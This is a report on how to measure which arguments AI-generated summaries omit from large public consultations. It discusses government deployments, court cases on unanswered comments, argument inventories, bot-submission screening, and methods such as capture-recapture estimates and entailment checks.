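# Measuring What AI Summaries Leave Out of Large Public Consultations

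## How AI condenses public input, and why omissions go unseen

In a public consultation, a government or other decision-making body publishes a proposal or a list of questions and invites anyone to reply in writing. Individuals, companies, charities and regulators all reply, with anything from one line in an online form to a long technical report. Officials then analyse the replies and usually publish a summary. The UK government runs around 500 consultations a year. According to its page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, analysing one by hand takes months and costs up to £100,000, and outside consultants often do the work.

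In the United States, the main equivalent is notice-and-comment rulemaking. After Congress passes a law, a federal agency drafts the detailed regulations that put it into effect. The agency publishes the draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and takes public comments before it issues a final rule. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs the process, requires the agency to respond to significant comments. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that the Act does not require the agency to consider how many people commented. Marcum and Paine, who both handled public comments in federal jobs, note that a high total can hide the few comments with information an agency could use to improve its rule.

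Marcum and Paine counted the rulemaking comments published on regulations.gov, the website that more than 200 federal agencies use for this purpose. The count rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000 to 2007 to about 279,000 a year in 2008 to 2015, and to 1.52 million a year in 2016 to 2025. Much of the volume comes from a small number of proposed rules that each attract a very large organised response, and such rules are becoming more common. AI may increase the numbers further. Skerry, in *Don’t Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, describes a Southern California air pollution authority that rejected a proposed rule on gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it.

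In this report, a submission is one person's or organisation's written contribution, and an argument is a claim together with its reason. A submission may contain several arguments, and thousands of submissions may make the same one. An argument's prevalence is the share of submissions that make it.

### Three ways of condensing submissions

A language model is a program, trained on a large amount of human writing, that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. It can summarize a set of submissions when instructed to. Ascher (2026) notes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that the output tends to sound confident whether or not it is accurate and complete. He also notes that the output depends partly on chance, so the same model may answer the same question differently when asked again.

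Each model also has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once. The instruction, the submissions and the answer must all fit within it. Fifty thousand submissions averaging 100 words total five million words, and whether they fit strongly influences which method an agency can use.

The simplest method is a single pass, in which the operator puts all the submissions into the model's context window and asks for a summary. Because the model has all the submissions at once, it can in principle connect two that make the same point thousands of pages apart. But it chooses what to include in one step, so there is no intermediate output to inspect.

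If the submissions are too long for the model to read at once, the operator can split them into batches, have the model summarise each batch, and then have it merge the summaries, over several rounds if necessary. This works for a consultation of any size, but a model merging summaries cannot restore an argument that an earlier round dropped. If an argument has a 70 per cent chance of surviving each of two rounds, and the rounds are independent, it has a 49 per cent chance of reaching the final summary. Rare arguments seem especially likely to be dropped, because an argument that appears in only one of fifty batch summaries has to compete for space with points that appear in all fifty.

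The remaining method produces a table instead of prose. Officials or a model draw up a fixed list of themes, and the model assigns each submission to one or more of them, a step known as theme mapping. Some analysts first divide submissions into sections on single topics. PNNL, a US national laboratory, calls this "bracketing" and calls assigning subjects to the sections "categorization." Counting the submissions under each theme then shows how common it is, which prose summaries often leave out.

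A review of the water industry in England and Wales shows what the output looks like. The Independent Water Commission (2025), in its *Final Summary of Responses*, asked people which outcome of the water system mattered most to them, and 361 of those who chose "other" explained their answer. The summary gives the top five themes:

| Theme | Share of the 361 responses |
|---|---|
| Nationalisation | 19% |
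| Safe and clean water | 16% |
| Climate resilience | 11% |
| Holistic water management | 10% |
| Regulation and accountability | 9% |

The table shows how often each theme came up, but not the arguments people made. One person might want nationalisation because the state can borrow more cheaply, and another because private owners have neglected the pipes. Both count towards the 19 per cent, but neither reason appears in the table. The table also omits any theme that fewer than about 30 of the 361 people raised.

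In practice, agencies mix the methods. When the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revised the rules for Head Start, a programme for young children, staff used a language model to tag pieces of the comments by topic, sentiment and intent, then draft a summary for each topic. Subject experts reviewed the comments by topic and refined the drafts, according to *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule*, an entry in HHS's inventory of its AI uses. The department retired the system in February 2024.

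### Precision, recall and the missing argument

A small example shows the difference between two measures of how a summary can go wrong. Suppose a town asks residents whether to close its high street to cars, and the submissions contain ten distinct arguments. A model writes a six-claim summary. Five of the claims match arguments that people made, but the sixth, that closure would bring in more tourists, matches nothing anyone wrote.

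Precision is the share of the summary's claims that come from the submissions, here five out of six, or 83 per cent. Recall is the share of the arguments in the submissions that reached the summary, here five out of ten, or 50 per cent. For a consultation, the list of ten arguments is the argument inventory. The summary's coverage is its recall measured against that inventory, and the omission rate is one minus coverage.

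Deleting the claim about tourists raises precision to 100 per cent, so every sentence in the summary is true, but coverage is still 50 per cent. One of the five missing arguments might come from a letter in which the fire service points out that its engines can reach the care home only along that street. Only one submission made this argument, so its prevalence is tiny, but it is a decisive argument, meaning one that should change the decision if it is sound, however few people make it.

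False claims in a summary are easier to find than omissions. A reader who doubts the claim about tourists can search the submissions for the word or, if the summary cites its sources, open the ones cited. Six claims need six checks, however many people wrote in. But nothing in the summary shows that the fire service's letter is missing. To find it, someone has to go back to the submissions, and that work grows with the size of the consultation rather than the length of the summary.

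A knowledgeable reader can sometimes notice that a topic is missing. A planner, for example, might expect a summary to mention emergency access and see that it doesn't. But the planner can't tell from the summary whether nobody raised the point or the model dropped it. The planner also won't notice the absence of an argument they had never thought of, and collecting such arguments is arguably the purpose of a consultation.

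The computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena Glassman describe the same difficulty in ETHOS's *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025). A summary should leave out most of its input, so the difficulty is identifying what the model left out inappropriately. They think only the person using the summary can fully judge that, because it depends on what the summary is for, yet that person turned to a model because there was too much to read. They also doubt that testing in advance can resolve this. A poor result on past documents is a reason for concern, but a good one does not show that the next summary, of comments on a different law, will be complete.

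For a similar reason, Ascher argues that agencies should not use a model where verifying its output takes as much effort as doing the analysis. A lawyer can check a model's conclusion that a rule fits one court case, but checking that the rule fits all relevant precedent is far harder, because the lawyer has to think of the cases the model left out. Ascher is unsure whether summaries of large comment records pass this test, since validating one may mean reviewing the comments again.

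Ascher suggests an easier safeguard for language models in general, which is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. This should catch omissions that happen by chance, but it won't catch systematic ones. If a model tends to drop arguments that only one respondent makes, five summaries may all omit the fire service's letter and still agree closely.

Human analysts working through thousands of forms also leave things out, and senior officials have always relied on summaries by fallible subordinates, as Ascher acknowledges. It is therefore fairer to compare an AI summary with the one tired people would otherwise have written than with a perfect one. The main change is speed, which makes it more likely that nobody will read the submissions at all.

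### The extent of use by late 2026

The best-documented government tool is the UK's Consult, which groups free-text answers into themes. The government built it as part of a set of AI tools called Humphrey. In May 2025, *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (2025), from the UK's technology department, DSIT, announced Consult's first live use, on a Scottish Government consultation. Consult was then used on the Independent Water Commission's much larger call for evidence. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, it sorted more than 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours, at a cost of £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The government reports that the tool was at least as accurate as human reviewers, but that finding is about sorting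 responses into themes, and a response can be placed under the right theme while its argument is lost.

The sorting cost £240, or about half a penny per response. The 22 hours of checking come to about a second and a half per response. In that time, experts can test a sample or look over the themes for anything odd, but they cannot reread every submission.

The Independent Water Commission received 50,114 responses, 48,345 of them through four campaigns run by outside organisations. Two of those campaigns, with 4,146 responses between them, did not follow the official questionnaire, so the Commission considered them separately. Policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities one by one. Dividing the work this way seems sensible, because detailed technical arguments are probably more common in the long submissions. But it leaves members of the public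 who make unusual arguments dependent on the tool and the 22 hours of checking.

In October 2025, Canada's industry department, ISED, asked the public 26 questions about a new national AI strategy and received over 64,600 responses from more than 11,300 participants. It used AI to produce a prose summary of them. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), staff used a commercial survey tool and a purpose-built system running four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to read the submissions and identify common themes. Human reviewers then "validated and refined" the results. ISED says the approach gave "comprehensive representation of all perspectives" months faster than traditional methods.

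The published summary covers the online consultation in three pages, using phrases such as respondents "strongly emphasized" one thing and "many" warned of another. *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, from the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, notes that the summary gave no hard numbers on how many people held each view, and estimates them from the data. The department stated that its system sorted responses into categories with a success rate of at least 90 per cent, but according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, it did not explain how it judged success. A success rate for sorting does not establish a claim of comprehensive representation, which depends on recall, meaning how much of what respondents said was captured.

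Before the current models existed, the CDO Council (2021), a body of US federal chief data officers, piloted language-processing software on rulemaking comments. More recently, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has developed a tool that uses generative AI to identify the stance of each comment. HHS's inventory entry *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments* explains the choice of generative AI by noting that a classifier trained on the comments for one rule may not work for the next, while a general model can. The entry lists the documentation for the training and evaluation data as "missing or not available". Extracting only the stance also reduces a submission to something like a vote and discards the commenter's reasons.

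Steven Bradbury, deputy secretary of the Department of Transportation, said in July 2026 that AI can help the department understand and quickly answer the tens of thousands of comments it gets on its complicated rules, CDO Magazine reported. The department also plans to use Google's Gemini model to draft the rules themselves. One official quoted by Undark (2026) thought a draft should take no more than 20 minutes.

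Lawyers and former officials have begun to worry about legal challenges to such rules. In July, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported concerns that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. In an August Bloomberg story, excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), former federal officials warned that courts may overturn actions associated with the technology. The story attributes this risk to opacity, since the law requires reasoned decisions and it is generally not possible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. Ascher's concern is that comments are left out, which could happen even if the models were transparent. An agency cannot respond to a comment that never reached the people writing the rule, and a court can strike down a rule because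 the agency failed to respond to comments.

Official guidance may follow. The Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, sought a consultant in April 2026 for a project on processing public comments, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). In October, the Conference asked the public how agencies should process comments.

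## Deciding which arguments a summary ought to contain

Measuring what a summary omits requires a list of the arguments it should contain. A three-page summary of thousands of submissions has to leave most arguments out, so the list should include only those whose omission would matter. An argument that many people made belongs on the list because leaving it out would misrepresent what the public wrote. A decisive argument also belongs there, even if only one person made it, because officials who never see it may make the wrong decision.

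The number of people who make an argument is a poor guide to how much it matters to the decision. Officials can probably predict the most common arguments before they consult anyone, but an argument that depends on specialist or local knowledge may come from only one or two people. Courts that review consultations have also cared more about whether officials dealt with an argument than about how many people made it.

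### Arguments that the law expects officials to consider

The US Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) concerned air pollution that drifts from one state into another and forms ozone. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) planned to reject many states' own pollution plans and impose a single federal plan on 23 states. To choose the pollution controls, it looked for the point at which further spending in the polluting states would improve the air downwind very little. The agency assumed that all 23 states would take part.

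Some commenters warned that EPA would have to redo its modelling if it ended up treating some states differently. The majority opinion cites two industry groups, the Air Stewardship Coalition and the Portland Cement Association, as examples. EPA said in its final rule that the plan would continue in the remaining states if any dropped out, but did not explain whether the same controls would still be cost-effective. Other courts then blocked EPA's rejection of several states' plans, and 12 of the 23 states dropped out. Those 12 accounted for over 70 per cent of the emissions EPA had meant to address.

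In June 2024 the Supreme Court voted five to four to stay the rule, which suspended enforcement, while the case continued, against the states and companies that had sued. The majority thought EPA had probably ignored "an important aspect of the problem". EPA argued that it had considered the concern, and pointed to its provision about states dropping out. The majority replied that "awareness is not itself an explanation".

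Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, doubted that anyone had raised the concern. Under the Clean Air Act, a court can hear only objections raised with "reasonable specificity" during the comment period. The closest comment Barrett could find was one sentence, which said that EPA would need "a new assessment and modeling of contribution" if it treated the state plans differently from how it had proposed. The sentence did not mention states dropping out later, or say that the cost-effective controls would change. In the surrounding passage, the commenter was objecting that EPA had proposed the federal plan before it finished rejecting the states' plans, so EPA had read the sentence as a complaint about timing and answered it as one. The majority called this kind of reading "hair-splitting" and held that commenters only have to put the agency on notice of the substance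 of an objection.

The justices read the same sentence and disagreed about whether it contained the argument. Anyone building an argument inventory will face the same problem on a smaller scale. "Objects to the order of EPA's steps" would be a fair short label for that comment, but it omits the part the majority relied on. An inventory entry should therefore record both the topic and the consequence the commenter predicted, which here was that EPA would have to redo its modelling.

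The majority did not find the plan itself unreasonable, and EPA may have had a good answer to the objection. In April 2024 it explained that it had set the controls from nationwide data and that they did not depend on the number of states. This came too late, because the Clean Air Act bars courts from considering explanations an agency gives after it issues a rule. So an argument can be wrong and still halt a rule if the agency does not answer it in time. An agency that wants its rule to survive in court needs to see every argument that calls for an answer, not only the decisive ones.

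The failure to answer also had consequences outside the court. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program highlights Barrett's warning that the stay would leave upwind states free to add to their neighbours' ozone for several years. The case is imperfect evidence about summaries, since EPA's staff had read the comments and the Court was only predicting who would win. But it shows that a sentence a summary could easily drop can have large effects.

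UK courts apply four requirements known as the Gunning principles, which come from a 1985 case against Brent council in London. A public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, and allow them enough time. It must also take the responses "conscientiously" into account when it decides. The UK Supreme Court endorsed these requirements in *Moseley v Haringey* (2014). According to a Legal Action Group textbook, they apply even when the body chose to consult voluntarily, and a court can usually quash a decision that follows a breach.

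In *Kohler v Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime* (2018), the High Court reviewed a decision to close 37 police stations in London. It quashed the closure of the Wimbledon station because the Mayor's Office had failed to consider one suggestion made in the consultation, as Local Government Lawyer's *Decision to close 36 police stations in London lawful, Divisional Court rules* reports. The local Liberal Democrats had argued that the office should postpone that closure until it had evaluated the effect of new technology. The court let the other 36 closures stand. According to the claimant's lawyers, it accepted that the same point could have applied to other stations, but it had no evidence that anyone had made it about them.

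The judges also said that "the summary of the consultation responses was not adequate", but this alone did not make the other closures unlawful. The inadequate summary mattered in law when someone could point to a particular argument that the office had not considered.

According to the Consultation Institute's *Further reflections on the Kohler v MOPAC case*, a popular reaction to the judgment was that judges could not seriously expect decision-makers to read a particular person's submission. Decision-makers who don't read submissions can only consider an argument if somebody else passes it on, so the duty to consider responses depends in practice on the summary.

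### Weighted and unweighted coverage

Suppose a council proposes to demolish a swimming pool and build flats on the site. The submissions contain six arguments against the plan, and a model writes a summary that includes the three most common ones.

| Argument | People who made it | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Local children learn to swim there | 600 | Yes |
| The next nearest pool is 40 minutes away by bus | 300 | Yes |
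| The flats would bring traffic to a narrow road | 150 | Yes |
| Older people use the pool on their doctors' advice | 40 | No |
| The entrance hall has a well-known mural | 8 | No |
| The deed that gave the town the land forbids housing on it | 2 | No |

People made these arguments 1,100 times in total, and 1,050 of those mentions were of arguments in the summary, so coverage weighted by mentions is 95 per cent. Unweighted coverage counts each argument once, and the summary includes three of the six, or 50 per cent. Only the argument about the deed is decisive, because the council can't build the flats if the argument is right. The summary leaves it out, so coverage of decisive arguments is zero.

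A summary that included the point about the deed instead of the point about traffic would be far more useful to the council. Its unweighted coverage would still be 50 per cent, but its weighted coverage would fall to 82 per cent. If the council chose between the two summaries by weighted coverage, it would pick the one that left out the deed.

Weighted coverage is still worth reporting. Councillors have good reason to want to know what most respondents care about, and a summary with low weighted coverage would mislead them about that. But quoting the 95 per cent alone could wrongly suggest that only 5 per cent of what mattered was missing.

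Unweighted coverage has a different weakness. It depends on how finely the tester divides the arguments. Suppose the tester splits the point about children into four, for school lessons, toddler classes, holiday courses and the swimming club, and the summary mentions all four. The inventory now has nine arguments, six of which are in the summary, so unweighted coverage rises from 50 to 67 per cent even though the summary has not changed.

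A list of the decisive arguments a summary omits is more useful than a percentage. Most consultations probably have only a few decisive arguments, so one omission can change the score by 20 or 50 points, and officials need to know which argument is missing. None of these scores measures whether a summary represents groups in proportion to their size, which matters more when officials are combining people's preferences.

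### Removing duplicates and bots

Before counting arguments, a tester has to find out which submissions are copies. Campaign groups often give their supporters a form letter to send, and campaign responses can make up most of the submissions to a consultation, as they did for the Independent Water Commission.

Suppose that 500 of the 600 people who mentioned children's swimming lessons sent the same letter. If the tester counts that letter once, weighted coverage in the pool example falls from 95 to 92 per cent. Unweighted coverage and coverage of decisive arguments don't change, because the argument stays in the inventory as long as the tester keeps one copy of the letter. Since 500 real people chose to send it, it seems best to report weighted coverage both with and without the duplicates.

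The method used to remove duplicate comments can also remove arguments. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied 1,260 comments on a US food-assistance rule and found that 475 were near-duplicates of one of nine form letters. They ignored punctuation and capitalization, compared the first 500 characters of each comment, and kept one comment from each matching group. This was reasonable for their purpose, which was to choose a varied sample of 40 comments for closer study. But if a shop owner had added a personal paragraph to the end of a form letter, the method could have discarded it. For an inventory, it would be safer to delete the text that matches the template and keep whatever the sender added.

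Najera and colleagues also excluded 13 comments whose attachments were scanned images that their software could not read. Anyone building an inventory should have such attachments transcribed, since a scanned letter is as likely as any other to contain a decisive argument.

Bots, programs that submit responses automatically, can distort the counts even more than campaigns can. In 2023 a UK government consultation on smoking and youth vaping, which included proposals to restrict disposable vapes, received 118,756 responses. The Department of Health and Social Care judged 90,835 (76 per cent) to be fraudulent. Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath studied the episode using the department's published reports and its answer to a freedom of information request. According to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference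 in a public health consultation* (2026), almost all of the bot responses targeted one question and opposed the restrictions, whereas four out of five valid respondents supported them.

The department excluded the flagged responses, and the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* reported that respondents strongly favoured a ban. If the department had counted every response, support would have been below 20 per cent.

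Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that every flagged submission consisted only of multiple-choice answers, so the bots changed the apparent balance of opinion without adding anything to an argument inventory. It also notes that Maani and Gilmore could not verify the department's classification or identify who had sent the responses. Some of the 90,835 flagged responses could therefore have been genuine, but excluding them cannot have removed any written arguments.

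Screening responses will be harder when bots write them. Torbidoni (2026) reports that two Dutch broadcasters allege AI generated one in three responses to a European Commission consultation on stricter tobacco laws. The broadcasters point to the tobacco company Philip Morris International. The company replied that it is committed to "facilitating participation" and that anti-tobacco lobbyists want to discredit views they don't share. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) quotes Maani and Gilmore as warning that consultations with fewer resources for screening may be at greater risk.

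A tester could exclude suspected bots from the counts but still read one copy of each distinct text they sent. The council can check a claim that a deed forbids housing, whoever sent it. But an argument that rests on personal experience, such as a supposed nurse's account of what happened on a ward, has little force unless the nurse exists. Keeping such arguments in the inventory with a note about their origin would let officials decide whether to look into them.

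### Extracting arguments and merging equivalents

The next step is to go through the remaining submissions and list every argument with its reason and a reference to the passage it came from, so that a second person can check each entry. In a consultation about several proposals, the entry should also record which of them the argument concerns, as the Wimbledon case suggests.

Different people word the same argument differently, so the tester has to merge equivalent entries. Merging too few inflates the inventory, while merging too many hides distinct arguments inside broader ones. One practical test is whether a single reply from officials would answer both entries. EPA's reply about the order of its steps did not answer the concern about its modelling, so by this test the two concerns are separate arguments, even if both came from one sentence.

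Software can help group arguments by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Najera and colleagues used embedding similarity, the closeness of two such lists, to sort 150 distinct labels for the arguments in their 40 sampled comments into 52 groups. They then had to correct the groups by hand. The software had put "healthy food access", an argument for the rule, in the same group as "reduced food access", an argument against it. It had also separated labels that expressed related concerns in different words, and merging these reduced the number of groups to 34.

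For a large consultation, a model will probably also have to do much of the extraction, so it matters whether different models would produce similar lists. Najera and colleagues tested this more directly. The rule in their study set the minimum range of food that shops had to stock to accept SNAP benefits, the US government's main food assistance program. It affected about 260,000 retailers and 47 million recipients.

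They asked four models whether the writer of each of the 1,260 comments supported or opposed the rule, and what the writer's main argument was, in one or two words. They repeated this with five differently worded instructions. They also labelled 150 comments themselves to check the models' answers. In a separate test, the models had to choose the main argument from a fixed rubric of 17 categories that experts had developed in earlier research on the same comments.

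| Model | Stance accuracy, free choice of labels | Average number of themes, free choice | Theme accuracy, expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93% | 232 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 237 | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 162 | 55% |
| Mistral Medium | 96% | 137 | 41% |

All four models were similarly good at telling support from opposition, but the number of themes they found ranged from 137 to 237. Mistral Medium had the highest stance accuracy and was the worst at matching the human choice of theme. Agencies tend to check figures like stance accuracy, but a high score does not show that a model has organised the arguments well.

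The labels also had little in common. To compare two sets of labels, Najera and colleagues divided the number of labels in both sets by the number in either. A score of 0 means no overlap, and 1 means the sets are identical. Sets produced by the same model with two differently worded instructions scored 0.13 on average, while sets from two different models scored 0.03.

The authors acknowledge that part of this gap is only a difference in wording, because the calculation treats "small business impact" and "small store burden" as entirely different. The models still disagreed in the 40-comment study, where the authors grouped paraphrases together, but they describe this as only a partial control.

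The same caveat seems to apply to the paper's most striking result. When the models chose their own labels, all four agreed on the theme of only 1.4 per cent of the comments. For 78.3 per cent, they gave three or four different themes, which the paper calls deep disagreement. Yet its example of deep disagreement is a comment with labels such as "reduced access", "access exception" and "food access". Many readers would consider at least some of these the same theme.

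The instructions may also have created disagreement. Each model had to choose one main argument per comment, so two models could have identified the same five arguments and picked different ones. Form letters made up 38 per cent of the comments, so the percentages depend heavily on how the models labelled nine texts. The study is good evidence that models differ in which argument they choose as the main one, but weaker evidence about what they would omit if asked for every argument, which is what an inventory requires.

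Even so, the spread in the number of themes is a problem for anyone reporting unweighted coverage. A summary that expressed 60 themes would cover 44 per cent of a list of 137 and 25 per cent of a list of 237. Two coverage figures are comparable only if the testers used the same inventory, or at least the same rules for splitting and merging themes.

It also seems unwise to build the inventory with the model that wrote the summary. A model's labels resembled its own earlier labels more than they resembled another model's, so it may well overlook the same things twice. An argument missing from both the summary and the inventory does not count as an omission, so the summary will score higher than it should. The same worry arises later, when a judge model decides whether the summary expresses each argument.

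### How a fixed list hides disagreement

Najera and colleagues found that four models categorised comments more consistently when all were given the expert rubric, but still often disagreed. With the rubric, each model used only 15 or 16 labels. The share of comments on which all four models agreed rose from 1.4 to 29.9 per cent, and deep disagreement fell from 78.3 to 12.4 per cent. The models split between two themes on almost half of the comments.

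The paper argues that the rubric suppressed the disagreement without resolving it. The models had far fewer ways to differ, because they would tend to put an argument that fitted no category well into the nearest one. The accuracy figures partly support this. If the rubric had made the correct theme clear, the models should have matched the human labels closely, but they matched them for only 41 to 70 per cent of the comments. Those labels are one team's reading of 150 comments, so some of the mismatches may have been reasonable interpretations.

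A fixed list can also miss rare arguments. The experts built this one from a random sample of 303 of the 1,260 comments, so an argument that appeared in only one comment had a 76 per cent chance of being outside the sample, and one that appeared in two had a 58 per cent chance. Such categories can work well for counting common themes, but an inventory that has to include decisive arguments must draw on every submission and allow new entries.

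Najera and colleagues then tested whether people and models could improve each other's readings. They chose 40 comments, with equal numbers from each level of disagreement and half from attached documents. The four models and one human annotator each labeled every comment independently. In a second round, all five received the models' labels and could revise their own.

| Labeller | Kept own label | Moved to another's label | Gave a new label |
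|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 | 9 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium | 23 | 11 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 5 | 12 |
| Human annotator | 19 | 12 | 9 |

The human annotator made 21 label changes, more than any model, and nine of them introduced an idea that no model had produced in the first round. The annotator also kept at least one label that no model produced in either round. A trainee dietitian in rural Wisconsin had written about families with little access to shops or transport. The models assigned labels about access and nutrition, while the annotator chose food insecurity in both rounds, reasoning that it was slightly broader than access.

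In another comment, a convenience store worker objected that a rule on how many units of each product a shop must display would cause perishable food to spoil. Three of the models labelled this as a burden or an impact on small shops. Only Gemini's label, "inventory waste", kept the worker's reason. Keeping the reason matters more for an inventory of arguments than choosing the best label, because an official could answer a general complaint about burdens without addressing spoilage.

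The study had only one annotator, and it measured how labels changed, not whether they improved. The count of new labels also depends on how the researchers grouped similar ones. Of Llama's 40 second-round labels, half counted as new before the researchers merged groups by hand, and 12 did afterwards. Still, the study supports using more than one reader, at least one of them human, and having them work separately before they compare results. A reader who starts from a model's list may improve its wording but is less likely to notice what is missing.

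### Marking the decisive arguments

Once the inventory is complete, people who understand the decision mark the decisive arguments in it. A consultation with tens of thousands of submissions might produce an inventory of a few hundred entries, which an expert can read in a day. For the swimming pool, the council would want a lawyer among the experts, since a leisure manager might not realise what the deed implies.

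The experts should do this before they see the summary, because an argument may seem more important once a summary has featured it. They should also work without the counts, because someone who sees "600 people" beside one argument and "2 people" beside another will find it hard to treat the two equally.

The lawyer doesn't have to check whether an argument is sound before marking it, and can mark the argument about the deed as decisive before anyone has found a copy of the deed. After *Ohio v. EPA*, a US agency would also want a separate mark for arguments that need a reply even though they probably wouldn't change the decision.

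Experts will sometimes disagree, as the justices did. If one of them marks an argument and another doesn't, it seems sensible to keep the mark, because an unimportant argument adds a line or two to the summary, while the agency could lose its rule if an important one is left out. The tester should still report how often the experts agreed, because a list of decisive arguments that only one expert marked is weak grounds for rejecting a summary. Experts also share assumptions with the officials who wrote the proposal, and may dismiss an argument for the same reason the officials never thought of it.

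### Estimating what the inventory lacks

The experts can mark only arguments that somebody extracted. A method ecologists use to count fish can estimate how many arguments no reader found, though it can't identify them. Ecologists catch some fish in a lake, tag and release them, and later catch some more. If most of the second catch is already tagged, the first catch must have included most of the fish in the lake.

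For an inventory, two people known as coders read the same submissions independently and each list the arguments they find. Suppose the first coder finds 40 and the second finds 35, and 28 arguments are on both lists. The first coder found 28 of the second coder's 35, or 80 per cent. If the first coder found 80 per cent of all the arguments, and that came to 40, there must be 50 in total. As a formula:

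estimated total = (first coder's count × second coder's count) ÷ number in common = (40 × 35) ÷ 28 = 50

Between them, the coders found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 different arguments, so the estimate implies that the submissions contain about three more that neither coder noticed.

This assumes that the coders worked independently, so that one coder's finding an argument made the other no more likely to find it, and that all arguments are about equally easy to find. The second assumption is almost certainly false for a consultation. Both coders will notice an argument that appears in 600 submissions, but both could easily miss one in the middle of a 90-page technical report. The obvious arguments increase the overlap between the two lists, which makes the coders look more thorough than they are and the estimate too low.

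The coders could have missed many more arguments than these figures suggest. Suppose 25 of the 28 shared arguments were so common that no careful reader could have missed them. Of the harder arguments, the first coder then found 15 and the second found 10, with three in common. Applying the formula to the harder arguments alone gives (15 × 10) ÷ 3 = 50, and adding back the 25 obvious ones gives a total of 75. The coders would then have missed about 28 arguments instead of three, all of them hard to find.

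An incomplete inventory can make a summary's measured coverage higher than its true coverage. A summary that expresses 38 of the 47 arguments in the inventory has a measured coverage of 81 per cent. If it contains none of the arguments missing from the inventory, its true coverage is 76 per cent if there are 50 arguments in all, and 51 per cent if there are 75.

Separating common arguments from rare ones before applying the formula should therefore give a more realistic but less precise estimate. The overlap is only three rare arguments, so one more or one fewer changes the estimate considerably. An overlap of two would put the total at 100, and an overlap of four would put it at about 63.

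Errors can also raise the estimate. If the coders word the same argument differently and the tester fails to recognise four of the 28 matches, the first estimate rises from 50 to 58. The tester should settle which entries are equivalent before counting the overlap. Coders with different specialisms can also make the estimate too high. If an engineer and a lawyer each notice mainly the arguments in their own field, their lists will overlap less than they would by chance.

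Two language models can replace the human coders, which makes the exercise cheap enough to repeat. But models trained on similar text may overlook similar arguments. Their lists would then overlap heavily, and the estimated number of missing arguments would be close to zero. Pairing a model with a person is probably safer. If their lists overlap much less than the two models' lists do, that is a sign that the models miss the same arguments.

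## Checking whether each argument survived

After completing the inventory, the tester decides whether the summary expresses each argument in it. This is easy when the summary repeats an argument or never mentions its subject, but harder when the summary is vague. For example, the only trace of the argument that a deed forbids housing on the swimming pool site might be the sentence "Some respondents raised legal concerns." That sentence may have been meant to cover the deed, but a councillor would learn nothing about the deed from it. A lenient check would still count the argument as covered, along with every other legal argument in the inventory.

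Now suppose the summary mentions "a covenant that rules out homes on the site". A lawyer would recognise the same argument, but a check based on shared words could record an omission. This mistake is less serious than the first, because anyone who looks into the supposed omission will soon find the sentence, whereas nobody looks into an argument marked as covered.

### Human readers

Two people can read the summary, independently mark every entry in the inventory, and then discuss the entries they disagree on. At two minutes per entry, marking 300 arguments would take each of them ten hours. That is practical for a summary that will inform a real decision, but not for an experiment that compares dozens of summaries.

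Careful readers also disagree. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) had two doctors compare 300 sentences from hospital records with summaries of the patients' stays. For each sentence, the doctors decided whether the summary stated its content directly, reflected it indirectly without a detail such as a value or a date, or did not reflect it at all. They agreed on 81 per cent of the sentences. In 33 of the 57 disagreements, one doctor chose "indirectly" and the other "not at all", which is the same problem as "legal concerns". A tester could use these three labels and report coverage twice, once counting only content stated directly and once also counting content reflected indirectly.

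Readers checking a summary need the inventory of arguments in front of them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions, and a similar share of the factual errors.

### Embeddings and entailment models

Of the automatic methods, embedding similarity takes the least computing power. Software computes an embedding for each argument and each summary sentence, then counts an argument as covered if its closest sentence is similar enough. But similarity tends to reflect whether two texts share a topic, not whether they make the same claim. This is why the software used by Najera and colleagues grouped together opposing arguments about food access. Similarly, a sentence about legal concerns would probably be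 fairly close to every legal argument. The tester also has to choose a similarity threshold, and a small change to it can move many arguments from covered to omitted. The same cautions apply to the embedding scores in the audit of Canada's AI strategy consultation, described later.

An entailment model is a smaller language model that estimates whether one text implies another. The tester supplies the summary as the first text and an argument as the second. In principle, this prevents a vague sentence from counting as a specific argument, since "respondents raised legal concerns" does not imply that a deed forbids housing. The model also needs little enough computing power to run on every argument. But it may miss a paraphrase that depends on background knowledge, such as the fact that a deed can contain a covenant. It may also mark a three-part argument as missing because the summary includes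 only two of the parts.

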